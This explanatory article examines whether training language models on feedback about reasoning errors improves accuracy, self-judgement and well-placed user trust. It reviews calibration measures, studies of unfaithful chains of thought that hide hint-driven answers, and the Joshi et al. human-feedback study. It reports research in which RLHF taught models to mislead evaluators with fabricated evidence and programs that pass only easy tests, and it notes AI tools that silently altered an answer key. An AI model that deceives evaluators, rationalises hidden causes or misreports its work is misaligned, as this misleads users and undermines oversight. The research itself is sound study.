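# Can training on feedback about reasoning errors make language models more trustworthy?

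## What it means to trust a model's answer and its explanation

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. When asked a question, it usually gives an answer and an explanation, which here means any text offered in support of the answer, whether before or after it. People use these explanations to decide whether to rely on the answer, but a model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Researchers have tried to reduce this problem by training models on error feedback, which is any training signal that carries information about what is wrong in a model's output. The signal may be a corrected answer, a written critique, a grade for each step of the reasoning, or just a mark of right or wrong.

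Someone asked a model whether the voice of the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin* is still alive. The model answered yes, because Robin Williams voices the Genie and is still alive. *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback* (Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) includes this reply among those collected for human correction. Williams did voice the Genie, but he died in 2014. The model's answer follows logically from its two claims, but the second is false. Nothing in the wording shows which claim is false, and a reader who remembers Williams in the role may trust the rest of the explanation because that part is correct.

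### How a model produces an answer and an explanation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its neural network. Developers first set the weights through pre-training, which adjusts them to improve the model's predictions on an immense collection of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the result as a base model with a broad stock of information. Unless the developer attaches a search engine or a similar tool, the model has no separate step for looking up whether a sentence is true, so it produces the claim that Williams is alive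 token by token, the same way it produces his name.

A reasoning chain is an explanation that sets out a series of steps leading to the answer. Many current systems produce one before they answer, and the order matters because later tokens depend on earlier ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning training immediately answered "sugar cube" and then fitted each line of the riddle to that answer, arguing that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning system considered several candidates before correctly answering "coffee bean". However, its chain was not rigorous. In one step, it said that a pencil and a candle fit the riddle well, but the reason it gave showed that they fit badly. A chain can therefore contain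 a reasoning error (a false fact, a missing fact, an irrelevant fact or an invalid inference) and still end with the correct answer.

After pre-training, developers can change a model's output by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. For the Genie question, the example might be a corrected reply such as "No, because Robin Williams voiced the Genie and died in 2014." The model learns to imitate this reply as training raises the probability of that text, whether or not the model would have produced anything like it on its own.

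Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own output. The model produces several replies to a question, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score may reflect human preferences, or it may come from an automatic check against a known answer. In the second case the reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct, which makes it an outcome reward. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, use a common algorithm that compares the replies within a group:

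advantage of a reply = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model gives eight replies to the Genie question. Two end in "no" and score 1, and six end in "yes" and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right reply has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight were right or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. The advantage applies to the whole reply, including the reasoning chain, so training strengthens even a faulty chain if it happens to end in the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, a guess is right half the time.

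### Trust, warranted trust and reliance

Joshi and colleagues describe confident but nonsensical reasoning chains as a significant obstacle to gaining users' trust. The Genie reply also carries the opposite risk, that the user will trust it.

Trust is an attitude of the user. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) holds that a person trusts a model when they believe it will keep to some contract and accept being vulnerable if it does not. The "contract" is the particular thing the user is counting on, such as the answers being correct. Trust is only at issue when the user risks something. Trustworthiness is a property of the model, its ability to keep the contract. People may trust an untrustworthy model or ignore a trustworthy one.

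A user's trust in a model is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a polished user interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to occur together because well-funded projects can afford both, but a user who trusts the model because of its interface would still trust it if its predictions got worse. To test whether trust is warranted, they propose measuring the user's trust, making the model worse or replacing it with a perfect one, and measuring trust again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

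Fluent prose, like the interface, can lead to unwarranted trust. If a user believes the Genie reply because it reads well, and would believe an equally fluent reply from a worse model, their trust is unwarranted even when the answer is right. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes a similar distinction: warranted trust will mostly be appropriate, but trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

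Most users have a single answer to judge, so they need to know more than whether a model is good on average. Jacovi and Miller compare two models that are each right half the time. The first is random. The second is right more often on some kinds of case than on others, and an explanation reveals the pattern, so a user can anticipate when the model will be correct. Trust is well placed, in this sense, when users trust the right answers and not the wrong ones.

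Reliance, the term researchers use for what a person does with an answer, is a separate matter. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as behaviour in which the user adopts a wrong output or hands over a task that it would have been better to keep. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice or avoiding a useful system altogether. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires the user to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will get most questions right without meeting that definition.

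Trust affects how much people rely on a system but does not fully determine it. People short of time may rely on a system they do not trust much. People may also trust a system more without relying on it more. In a small experiment by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), reported in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, participants who saw plausible but baseless explanations reported somewhat more trust but followed the system's advice no more often. Trust questionnaires are therefore weak evidence of what users will do.

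### Three outcomes that can improve separately

When a developer says a training method makes a model more trustworthy, the method may have improved any of three things. The first is answer accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. The second is self-judgement, the model's assessment of whether its own answer is correct, which is useful only if it tends to differ between right and wrong answers. The third is well-placed user trust, which means that users accept the right answers and doubt the wrong ones.

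Take a model that answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. When someone prompts it to check its work, it marks all 100 answers as right, and its user accepts all 100. Three changes to this situation each improve one outcome and leave the other two alone:

- Further training raises the number of right answers to 90. The model still marks everything as right and the user still accepts everything.
- The answers stay the same, but the model learns to flag 15 of the 20 wrong ones, at the price of also flagging 8 of the 80 right ones. The product does not display the flags, so the user goes on accepting all 100 answers.
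- The model stays the same, but the user starts to look up one key fact behind each answer, such as whether Robin Williams is alive. The user now rejects 12 of the wrong answers and 4 of the right ones.

One measure of the user's side is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It starts at 20%. In the third case, the user accepts 84 answers, 8 of them wrong, so false trust falls to 9.5%. It also falls in the first case, to 10%, but only because the model gives fewer wrong answers, not because the user has become more discerning. The share of wrong answers that the user accepts distinguishes the two cases, since it stays at 100% in the first and drops to 40% in the third. The share of right answers that the user rejects measures underreliance, and is 5% in the third case.

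Chen and colleagues trained small models to solve mathematics problems and found that the models' ability to judge their own solutions did not improve to match. When the models judged solutions written by a different model, training on problem-solving lowered one model's score from 59.8% to 55.2% and raised a larger one's from 64.5% to 68.8%. Skill at solving may therefore sometimes carry over to judging, but a developer cannot count on it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that users' trust can also change when explanations are worded to match the model's confidence, even though the model itself stays the same.

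### Measuring verdicts

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. In the example with 80 right answers out of 100, a judge that always returns "right" is 80% accurate but detects no errors. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the judge's accuracy on right answers with its accuracy on wrong ones. The constant judge scores 100% on the 80 right answers and 0% on the 20 wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The model that learned to flag errors accepts 72 of the 80 right answers (90%) and flags 15 of the 20 wrong ones (75%), so its balanced accuracy is 82.5%.

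On the test set that Joshi and colleagues used for self-judgement, a model could reach 85.7% accuracy by always giving the more common verdict.

### Measuring confidence

A model can also attach a number to its answer, such as "80% confident". Two properties of these numbers matter. Calibration means that the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, so 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

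The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures. Researchers commonly measure discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance,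 and 1.0 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

The table applies the three measures to the same 100 answers, 80 of them right, under four ways of stating confidence.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 80 answers (72 right), 40% for the other 20 (8 right) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
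| 99% for the same 80 answers, 85% for the other 20 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 100% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A model that states 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the same example with 60%. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) warns that calibration measures based on bins can unfairly reward this behaviour. A user who sees "80%" beside the Genie answer and every other answer can't use it to choose which to check.

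When the model states either 90% or 40%, its confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 864 pairs and ties in 672. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (864 + 336) ÷ 1,600 = 0.75. Raising the two confidence levels to 99% and 85% doesn't change the ranking or AUROC, but it makes the model badly overconfident. Its Brier score is then close to that of the model that always states 80%, although that model's fault is that it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so it is a convenient summary but doesn't show which of the two is poor.

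Results from real training show why it helps to report the measures together. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with an outcome reward on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, while AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50. Calibration error and the Brier score both improved from 0.53 to 0.37. A model that always states 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time would get exactly the same final values on all three measures. Most likely, the confidence statements had become no more informative, and calibration error fell because more of the confident answers were right.

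Discrimination also determines how many correct answers are lost when doubtful ones are withheld. In the table's second row, withholding the 20 answers with 40% confidence cuts the error rate among the remaining answers from 20% to 10%, but also removes 8 of the 80 correct ones. Stricter error targets remove many more. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, reaching a 5% error rate means discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95. These figures concern the recall of facts and may not apply to errors of inference in a long reasoning chain.

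## Why wrong answers come with convincing explanations

Wrong answers often come with convincing explanations, which make them more harmful. Much of the reason is how developers train models. Pre-training favours likely text over true text, and training on human approval can then reward answers whose faults people fail to notice. The explanation may also have little to do with the computation that produced the answer.

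### Likely text and true text

Pre-training works by reducing a quantity called the loss. For each token in the training text, the loss depends on the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss for one token = −log p(actual next token | the text before it)

Averaged over the whole collection, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people continued similar text in each way, whether or not those continuations are true. Suppose 60% of the relevant passages about Robin Williams date from his lifetime and treat him as alive, and 40% treat him as dead. If nothing in the prompt points to a date, a model that fits this text perfectly gives a 60% probability to the false statement that he is alive. This kind of training favors true statements only when people write them more often than false ones. They usually do for well-known facts, so models learn many accurate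 facts. The method is less reliable for facts that are rare, recent or often misreported.

The same training shapes the explanation. People who write "Yes, because" nearly always go on to give reasons for "yes". So once a model has produced a wrong "yes", the most likely continuation is an argument for it, with relevant names and a matching conclusion. Putting the reasoning before the answer doesn't add a check on the facts either, because a false step, like the one in the Genie reply, makes the wrong conclusion that follows from it more likely. Later training can make a model more likely to go back and revise a step, but pre-training doesn't specifically encourage this.

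### Explanations that do not describe the computation

Readers tend to take a reasoning chain as a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it is such a record. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it identifies all the important causes of the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. The paper gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may work through the problem properly, then copy 32 into the last step and give it as the answer without mentioning the hint.

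*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between information that passes from the prompt to the answer through the reasoning chain and information that passes directly. When it passes directly, the chain may look plausible and agree with the answer without having produced it.

In a well-known early study from 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the position of the options, and gave detailed reasons for the wrong options they picked.

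Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Learning to Self-Verify*, tested a more obvious influence by writing an answer into the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and asking the model to justify its choice. Models usually chose that answer, often when they would have chosen another without the hint. About 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations acknowledged the hint, as did about 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. Barez and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava, who caution that tests of this kind can overstate the problem.

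Lindsey and colleagues traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to its output when it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, which held the result of adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. In another case, the researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its reply derived 4 from an intermediate value of 0.8, but the trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes that this kind of invention is visible in the trace but not in the text.

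These experiments planted a cue or examined a single calculation. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested 15 frontier models for a bias that comes from the wording of the question itself. For example, a model that tends to answer "yes" to questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" may also answer "yes" to "Is Y larger than X?" and give a sensible-looking chain of reasoning both times. They found that models often seemed to settle on an answer because of such a bias and then build reasoning to justify it. They considered whether the models had instead recalled different facts each time, but concluded that several lines of evidence pointed to justification after the fact. They did not trace the models' internal computation.

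Some chains of thought do affect the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut each chain short after every sentence and recorded the answer the model would give at that point. If the answer stops changing early, it was probably fixed before the model wrote the rest of the chain. Results differ between models and tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports 2025 work showing that chains tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to solve the problem, and 2026 work showing that models often keep producing steps long after the answer is settled. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* also reports evidence that the chain matters more on computationally heavy problems and in models trained specifically for reasoning.

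Explanations that a model gives afterwards, on request, vary just as much. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, devised a check that needs no access to the model's internals. In their example, a model answered that a candidate with a biology degree was not a good fit for a senior software job. The researchers asked it to edit the résumé, in five words or fewer, so that it would answer yes, and it changed the degree to computer science. Given the edited résumé in a new session, the model answered yes, so the edit had correctly identified something that affected its decision. Across three families of open models, whether explanations passed such checks depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. Llama 2 70B, for instance, reliably made such edits for the sentiment of film reviews but not for the other three tasks.

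An unfaithful explanation can still support a correct answer. If the model says it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, a reader who checks that method will rightly accept 95, even though the model computed the sum differently. Unfaithful explanations are more dangerous when a hint or bias has produced a wrong answer, because the explanation then gives whatever argument fits and omits the actual cause. Faithfulness also matters for training on error feedback, because correcting a false step should change the answer if the answer depends on that step. If the answer comes straight from the prompt, the training may improve only the explanation and leave the model just as likely to be wrong.

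Experts also sometimes mistake a reasoning chain for an account of the model's internal reasoning. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on reasoning chains and found that 21.7% relied on this assumption in their method or in a claim about safety, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. Most of the evidence that chains can misrepresent internal reasoning comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, so it shows that the problem exists but not how often it occurs in the newest systems.

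### When approval rewards persuasion

After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human judgements of model outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. The method works well as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when they can't do so reliably.

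The experiment distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and the reward used in training, which approximates that person's judgement. If the reward misses the same errors that people miss, a model can raise its reward by exploiting those oversights. People will then approve of its output more often, even though the output is not correct more often.

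Wen and colleagues used two tasks for which they could check whether an answer was correct. The first, QuALITY, consists of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. They cut the four answer options to the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second, APPS, consists of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests. They started from Llama-2-7B for QuALITY and Deepseek-Coder-7B for APPS, each with about 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned both models to imitate example answers, then trained them with reinforcement learning.

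Wen and colleagues tried two rewards on QuALITY. They trained a task-specific reward model on people's verdicts on answers and arguments, given without a time limit, and a general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models and choose the better. For APPS, they had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they simulated one. In a pilot study, their evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

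People then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question, too little time to read the whole passage closely. For APPS, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

Approval rose in all three set-ups while correctness barely changed. The table shows how much approval rose, how often verdicts were mistaken, and how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

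| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in that set-up, 76% with the general reward model and 90% on APPS, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. The evaluators did not put in less effort either. On QuALITY, they used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

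The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Both versions of the QuALITY model invented evidence, but before training it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. One argument from before training began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, their fallacies were subtler and their invented evidence was more convincing. In a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, which led the evaluator to approve it. On APPS, the trained model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators could no longer find the fault by reading, so they relied on simple tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, whose error was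 easier to find.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded only true correctness, which meant choosing the right option on QuALITY or passing every test on APPS. Evaluators judged 160 of the original 250 questions in each task. Correctness went up this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the other rewards. On QuALITY, the training did not improve the arguments, which were mostly unconvincing and led many evaluators to choose "unsure". On APPS, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

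The first row of the table shows why the reward makes such a difference. If the reward were just these evaluators' verdict, a wrong answer would earn an average of 0.41 when argued in the original style and 0.65 when argued in the trained style. Reinforcement learning would therefore favour the trained style, although both answers are wrong. Under a correctness reward, both would earn 0, so training would not favour the more persuasive one.

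Feedback that consistently misses certain errors can make those errors more common, even when it doesn't come from humans. The APPS reward used only two easy tests and no human verdicts, yet training on it still produced misleading programs. Written corrections and critiques carry the same risk as approval if the people or models that supply them overlook the same faults as the eventual user. Rewarding correctness avoids the problem only where a reliable answer key exists, and outcome rewards also tend to make models overconfident.

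Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on the model that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF.

The 2024 experiment used models that were small even then. Current systems are far larger, and their developers combine many kinds of reward, so the percentages in the table should not be applied to them. But the mechanism doesn't depend on model size, only on a task that is hard to check and a reward that misses some errors. A more capable model may make fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be harder for people to spot.

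### How far the fault persists

Leading models still often give a wrong answer when they could have said that they didn't know, according to recent results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In the paper *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, which is never worse than refusing. AA-Omniscience instead subtracts a point for a wrong answer. A guess then earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it scores better than refusing only if the model is more likely right than wrong.

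The test also reports what the firm calls the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only questions that the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

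A low rate does not mean that a model answers more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its rate of 11% works out at about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and rate of 50% imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones, more of both than Gemini 4 Carbon. If a user accepted every full answer, false trust would be about 7% with Gemini 4 Carbon and 21% with Claude Opus 5.5.

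Progress has not been steady either. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, it rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The spread between models suggests that developers can reduce guessing considerably. But these figures measure only how often a model guesses on factual questions, not the quality of its explanations or how many readers would believe them.

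*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) examined explanations from six models directly. It used three short handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and cautious. Each model had to match the answers to the writers and state its confidence. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, with an average confidence of 67%. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, with an average confidence of 88%. It attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an adult in 90% of trials.

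After most of the matching trials, Lee revealed the true writers and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 produced the most self-critical explanations. A word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" appeared in 68 of its 114 explanations, compared with 18 of 96 for Claude Fable 5 and 2 of 114 for GPT-4o. In passages that Lee read, DeepSeek V4 correctly described how it had treated an interest in sport and a grammatical slip as signs of youth. Someone who read only its explanations could easily have taken it for the most careful model, but it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six when it judged the texts without any background information.

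Lee's study is small, so its results should be read narrowly. It used three texts on one topic, chosen because the 17-year-old's style runs against the usual expectation, and it had no human comparison group. The count of "stereotype" words doesn't separate self-criticism from other uses. Each trial was also a fresh session, so the model couldn't learn from its earlier explanations. Still, the result fits the account of pre-training given above. Once the right answer is in a model's context, a thoughtful admission of bias is a likely continuation, and a model can produce one without being able to avoid the bias. Lee also ran into this problem by accident during the study. AI tools used for the coding and analysis invented a quotation and a summary of a code review, and silently altered an answer key, before manual checks caught the errors.

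## The study of human feedback on reasoning errors

Joshi and colleagues had people correct and diagnose faulty reasoning chains like the one about the Genie. They then fine-tuned a model on this feedback and tested whether it answered more questions correctly and whether it became better at recognising errors. They cite a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside help, and can make it worse. If models can't find their own errors, people may have to point them out.

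The February 2024 AAAI workshop *Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning in the Era of Large Language Models* accepted the paper. It is short and its models are old, but it includes several kinds of error feedback on the same answers, which makes it possible to compare their effects.

### Questions and annotations

The researchers used two sets of yes-or-no questions. The first, StrategyQA, comes from *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021). Its questions don't spell out the steps needed to answer them. To answer "Can human nails carve a statue out of quartz?", for example, a person has to think to compare the hardness of the two materials, then know how hard each one is. Most questions take at least three steps, about two of which need outside facts. In a sample of 100 questions, experts with access to Wikipedia answered 87% correctly. Always answering "no" would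 score 53.9% on the original test set.

The task in the second set, Sports Understanding, is to judge whether a sentence is plausible. For example, "Johnny Gaudreau nutmegged the defender" is implausible because Gaudreau was an ice hockey player, and a nutmeg is a football move in which the ball goes between an opponent's legs.

Joshi and colleagues generated the answers with two open models, GPT-J for StrategyQA and Flan-T5 for Sports Understanding. They used few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt before the new question. The examples show the model what kind of reply to give without changing its weights.

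After two pilots, ten annotators worked on the answers for about a month. They first broke each question into simpler subquestions. The researchers added this task after finding in a pilot that it improved the rest of the annotators' work, but they did not train the model on the subquestions. The annotators then saw each explanation split into steps, and edited the model's text until both the answer and the explanation were correct. They also chose one or more error types and described each error, including the step where it occurred.

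The finished data covers 1,565 StrategyQA examples and 796 from Sports Understanding. The Genie example has these parts, with the symbols that the researchers use for them:

| Symbol | Part | Content |
|---|---|---|
| q | Question | Is the voice of the Genie from Disney's *Aladdin* still alive? |
| m | Model's answer and explanation | Yes, because Robin Williams voices the Genie and is still alive. |
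| c | Correction | No, because Robin Williams voiced the Genie and died in 2014. |
| t | Error type | Factual error |
| d | Error description | Step 2 wrongly has Williams still alive, when he died in 2014. |

Most chains contained at least one error, and most of the errors were factual. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a chain can have several types of error.

| Label | StrategyQA | Sports Understanding |
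|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 50.4% | 46.1% |
| Factual error | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| Irrelevant fact | 14.6% | 3.9% |
| Invalid inference | 11.2% | 5.2% |
| No error | 17.6% | 31.3% |

In one StrategyQA example, the model correctly answered that the racing driver Al Unser Jr. did not win the Space Race, but its explanation falsely called him the first American to win the Indianapolis 500. The researchers count this output as wrong. Because the labels describe the answer and explanation together, the 82.4% of StrategyQA chains with an error is not the share of wrong answers.

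Annotators can also disagree about what counts as an error. The paper gives no figure for agreement, but a similar project suggests that it may have been modest. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had five annotators label each step of chains from four datasets, including these two. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones, even after three pilot rounds to select and train the annotators. In 18% of the chains, there was at least one step on which no three annotators chose the same label. Of the remaining 1,002 chains, only 200 (20%) were judged fully correct, which is close to the 17.6% in the StrategyQA data, although some of the models were much larger.

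### How the feedback entered the training

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, rather than either of the models that had produced the answers. Their main method, multitask learning, treats each kind of feedback as a separate task and adjusts the model to

maximize p(c | q) + p(t | q, m) + p(d | q, m)

The vertical bar means "given". The first term is the probability that the model assigns to the correction given only the question. The second is the probability it assigns to the right error type given the question and the flawed answer, and the third is the probability it assigns to the annotator's description of the error given the same two things. Each task has its own instruction, such as "Predict error in the given answer". At test time, the researchers use the first task's instruction, so the model just answers the question.

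The first term doesn't include the flawed answer m. For the Genie question, it trains the model on a correct worked solution, without the claim that Williams is alive. Someone could have written the same solution without seeing any model's mistake. Information about errors can affect the model's answers in only two ways. The second and third tasks change weights that the first task also uses, and the correction may differ from a solution written from scratch because the annotator started from the model's text.

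Other research keeps the flawed responses in the training data. For example, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) pairs original responses with their rewrites to train the model to prefer the rewrites.

The second method, weighted self-consistency, uses the same fine-tuned model to sample several answers and check each one for errors, then takes a weighted vote. Answers that pass the check get a weight of 1, and those that fail get a smaller weight, α, which the researchers tune. Suppose the model answers the Genie question five times and α is 0.5. Three answers are "yes" and the model finds an error in each, while two are "no" and pass. "Yes" gets 1.5 votes and "no" gets 2, so "no" wins. If the model found errors in all five, "yes" would get 1.5 votes to 1 and win, as it would in an ordinary majority vote. The method therefore helps only if the model can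 tell good reasoning from bad.

The third method, refinement, trains the model to repair a draft. Its objective is

maximize p(t ; c | q, m)

where the semicolon means that the correction follows the error type in a single output. The model sees the question and the flawed answer, names the type of error and then writes the corrected version. This is the only one of the three methods in which the model learns to produce a correction while looking at the mistake.

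### Effects on answer accuracy

An earlier version of the work, *Improve multi-hop reasoning in LLMs by learning from rich human feedback*, appeared on the blog of Amazon Web Services, where several of the researchers worked. It applied the same three methods to Flan-T5. The table gives the share of correct final answers for both models. The first row gives results with four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning.

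| Method | Llama 2, StrategyQA | Llama 2, Sports | Flan-T5, StrategyQA | Flan-T5, Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 60.4% | 59.7% | 67.4% | 58.5% |
| Multitask learning | 60.8% | 74.7% | 66.2% | 54.3% |
| Weighted self-consistency | 57.9% | 68.2% | 61.1% | 51.3% |
| Refinement | 55.5% | 75.8% | 61.9% | 57.0% |

On StrategyQA, Llama 2 improved at best from 60.4% to 60.8%, a difference of less than one question, since its tests used about 200 questions from each set. The other two methods scored lower than prompting, though a five-point drop on 200 questions could be chance. On Sports Understanding, multitask learning gained 15 points and refinement 16. These gains are more than three times the sampling error of such a comparison, so the improvement is almost certainly real.

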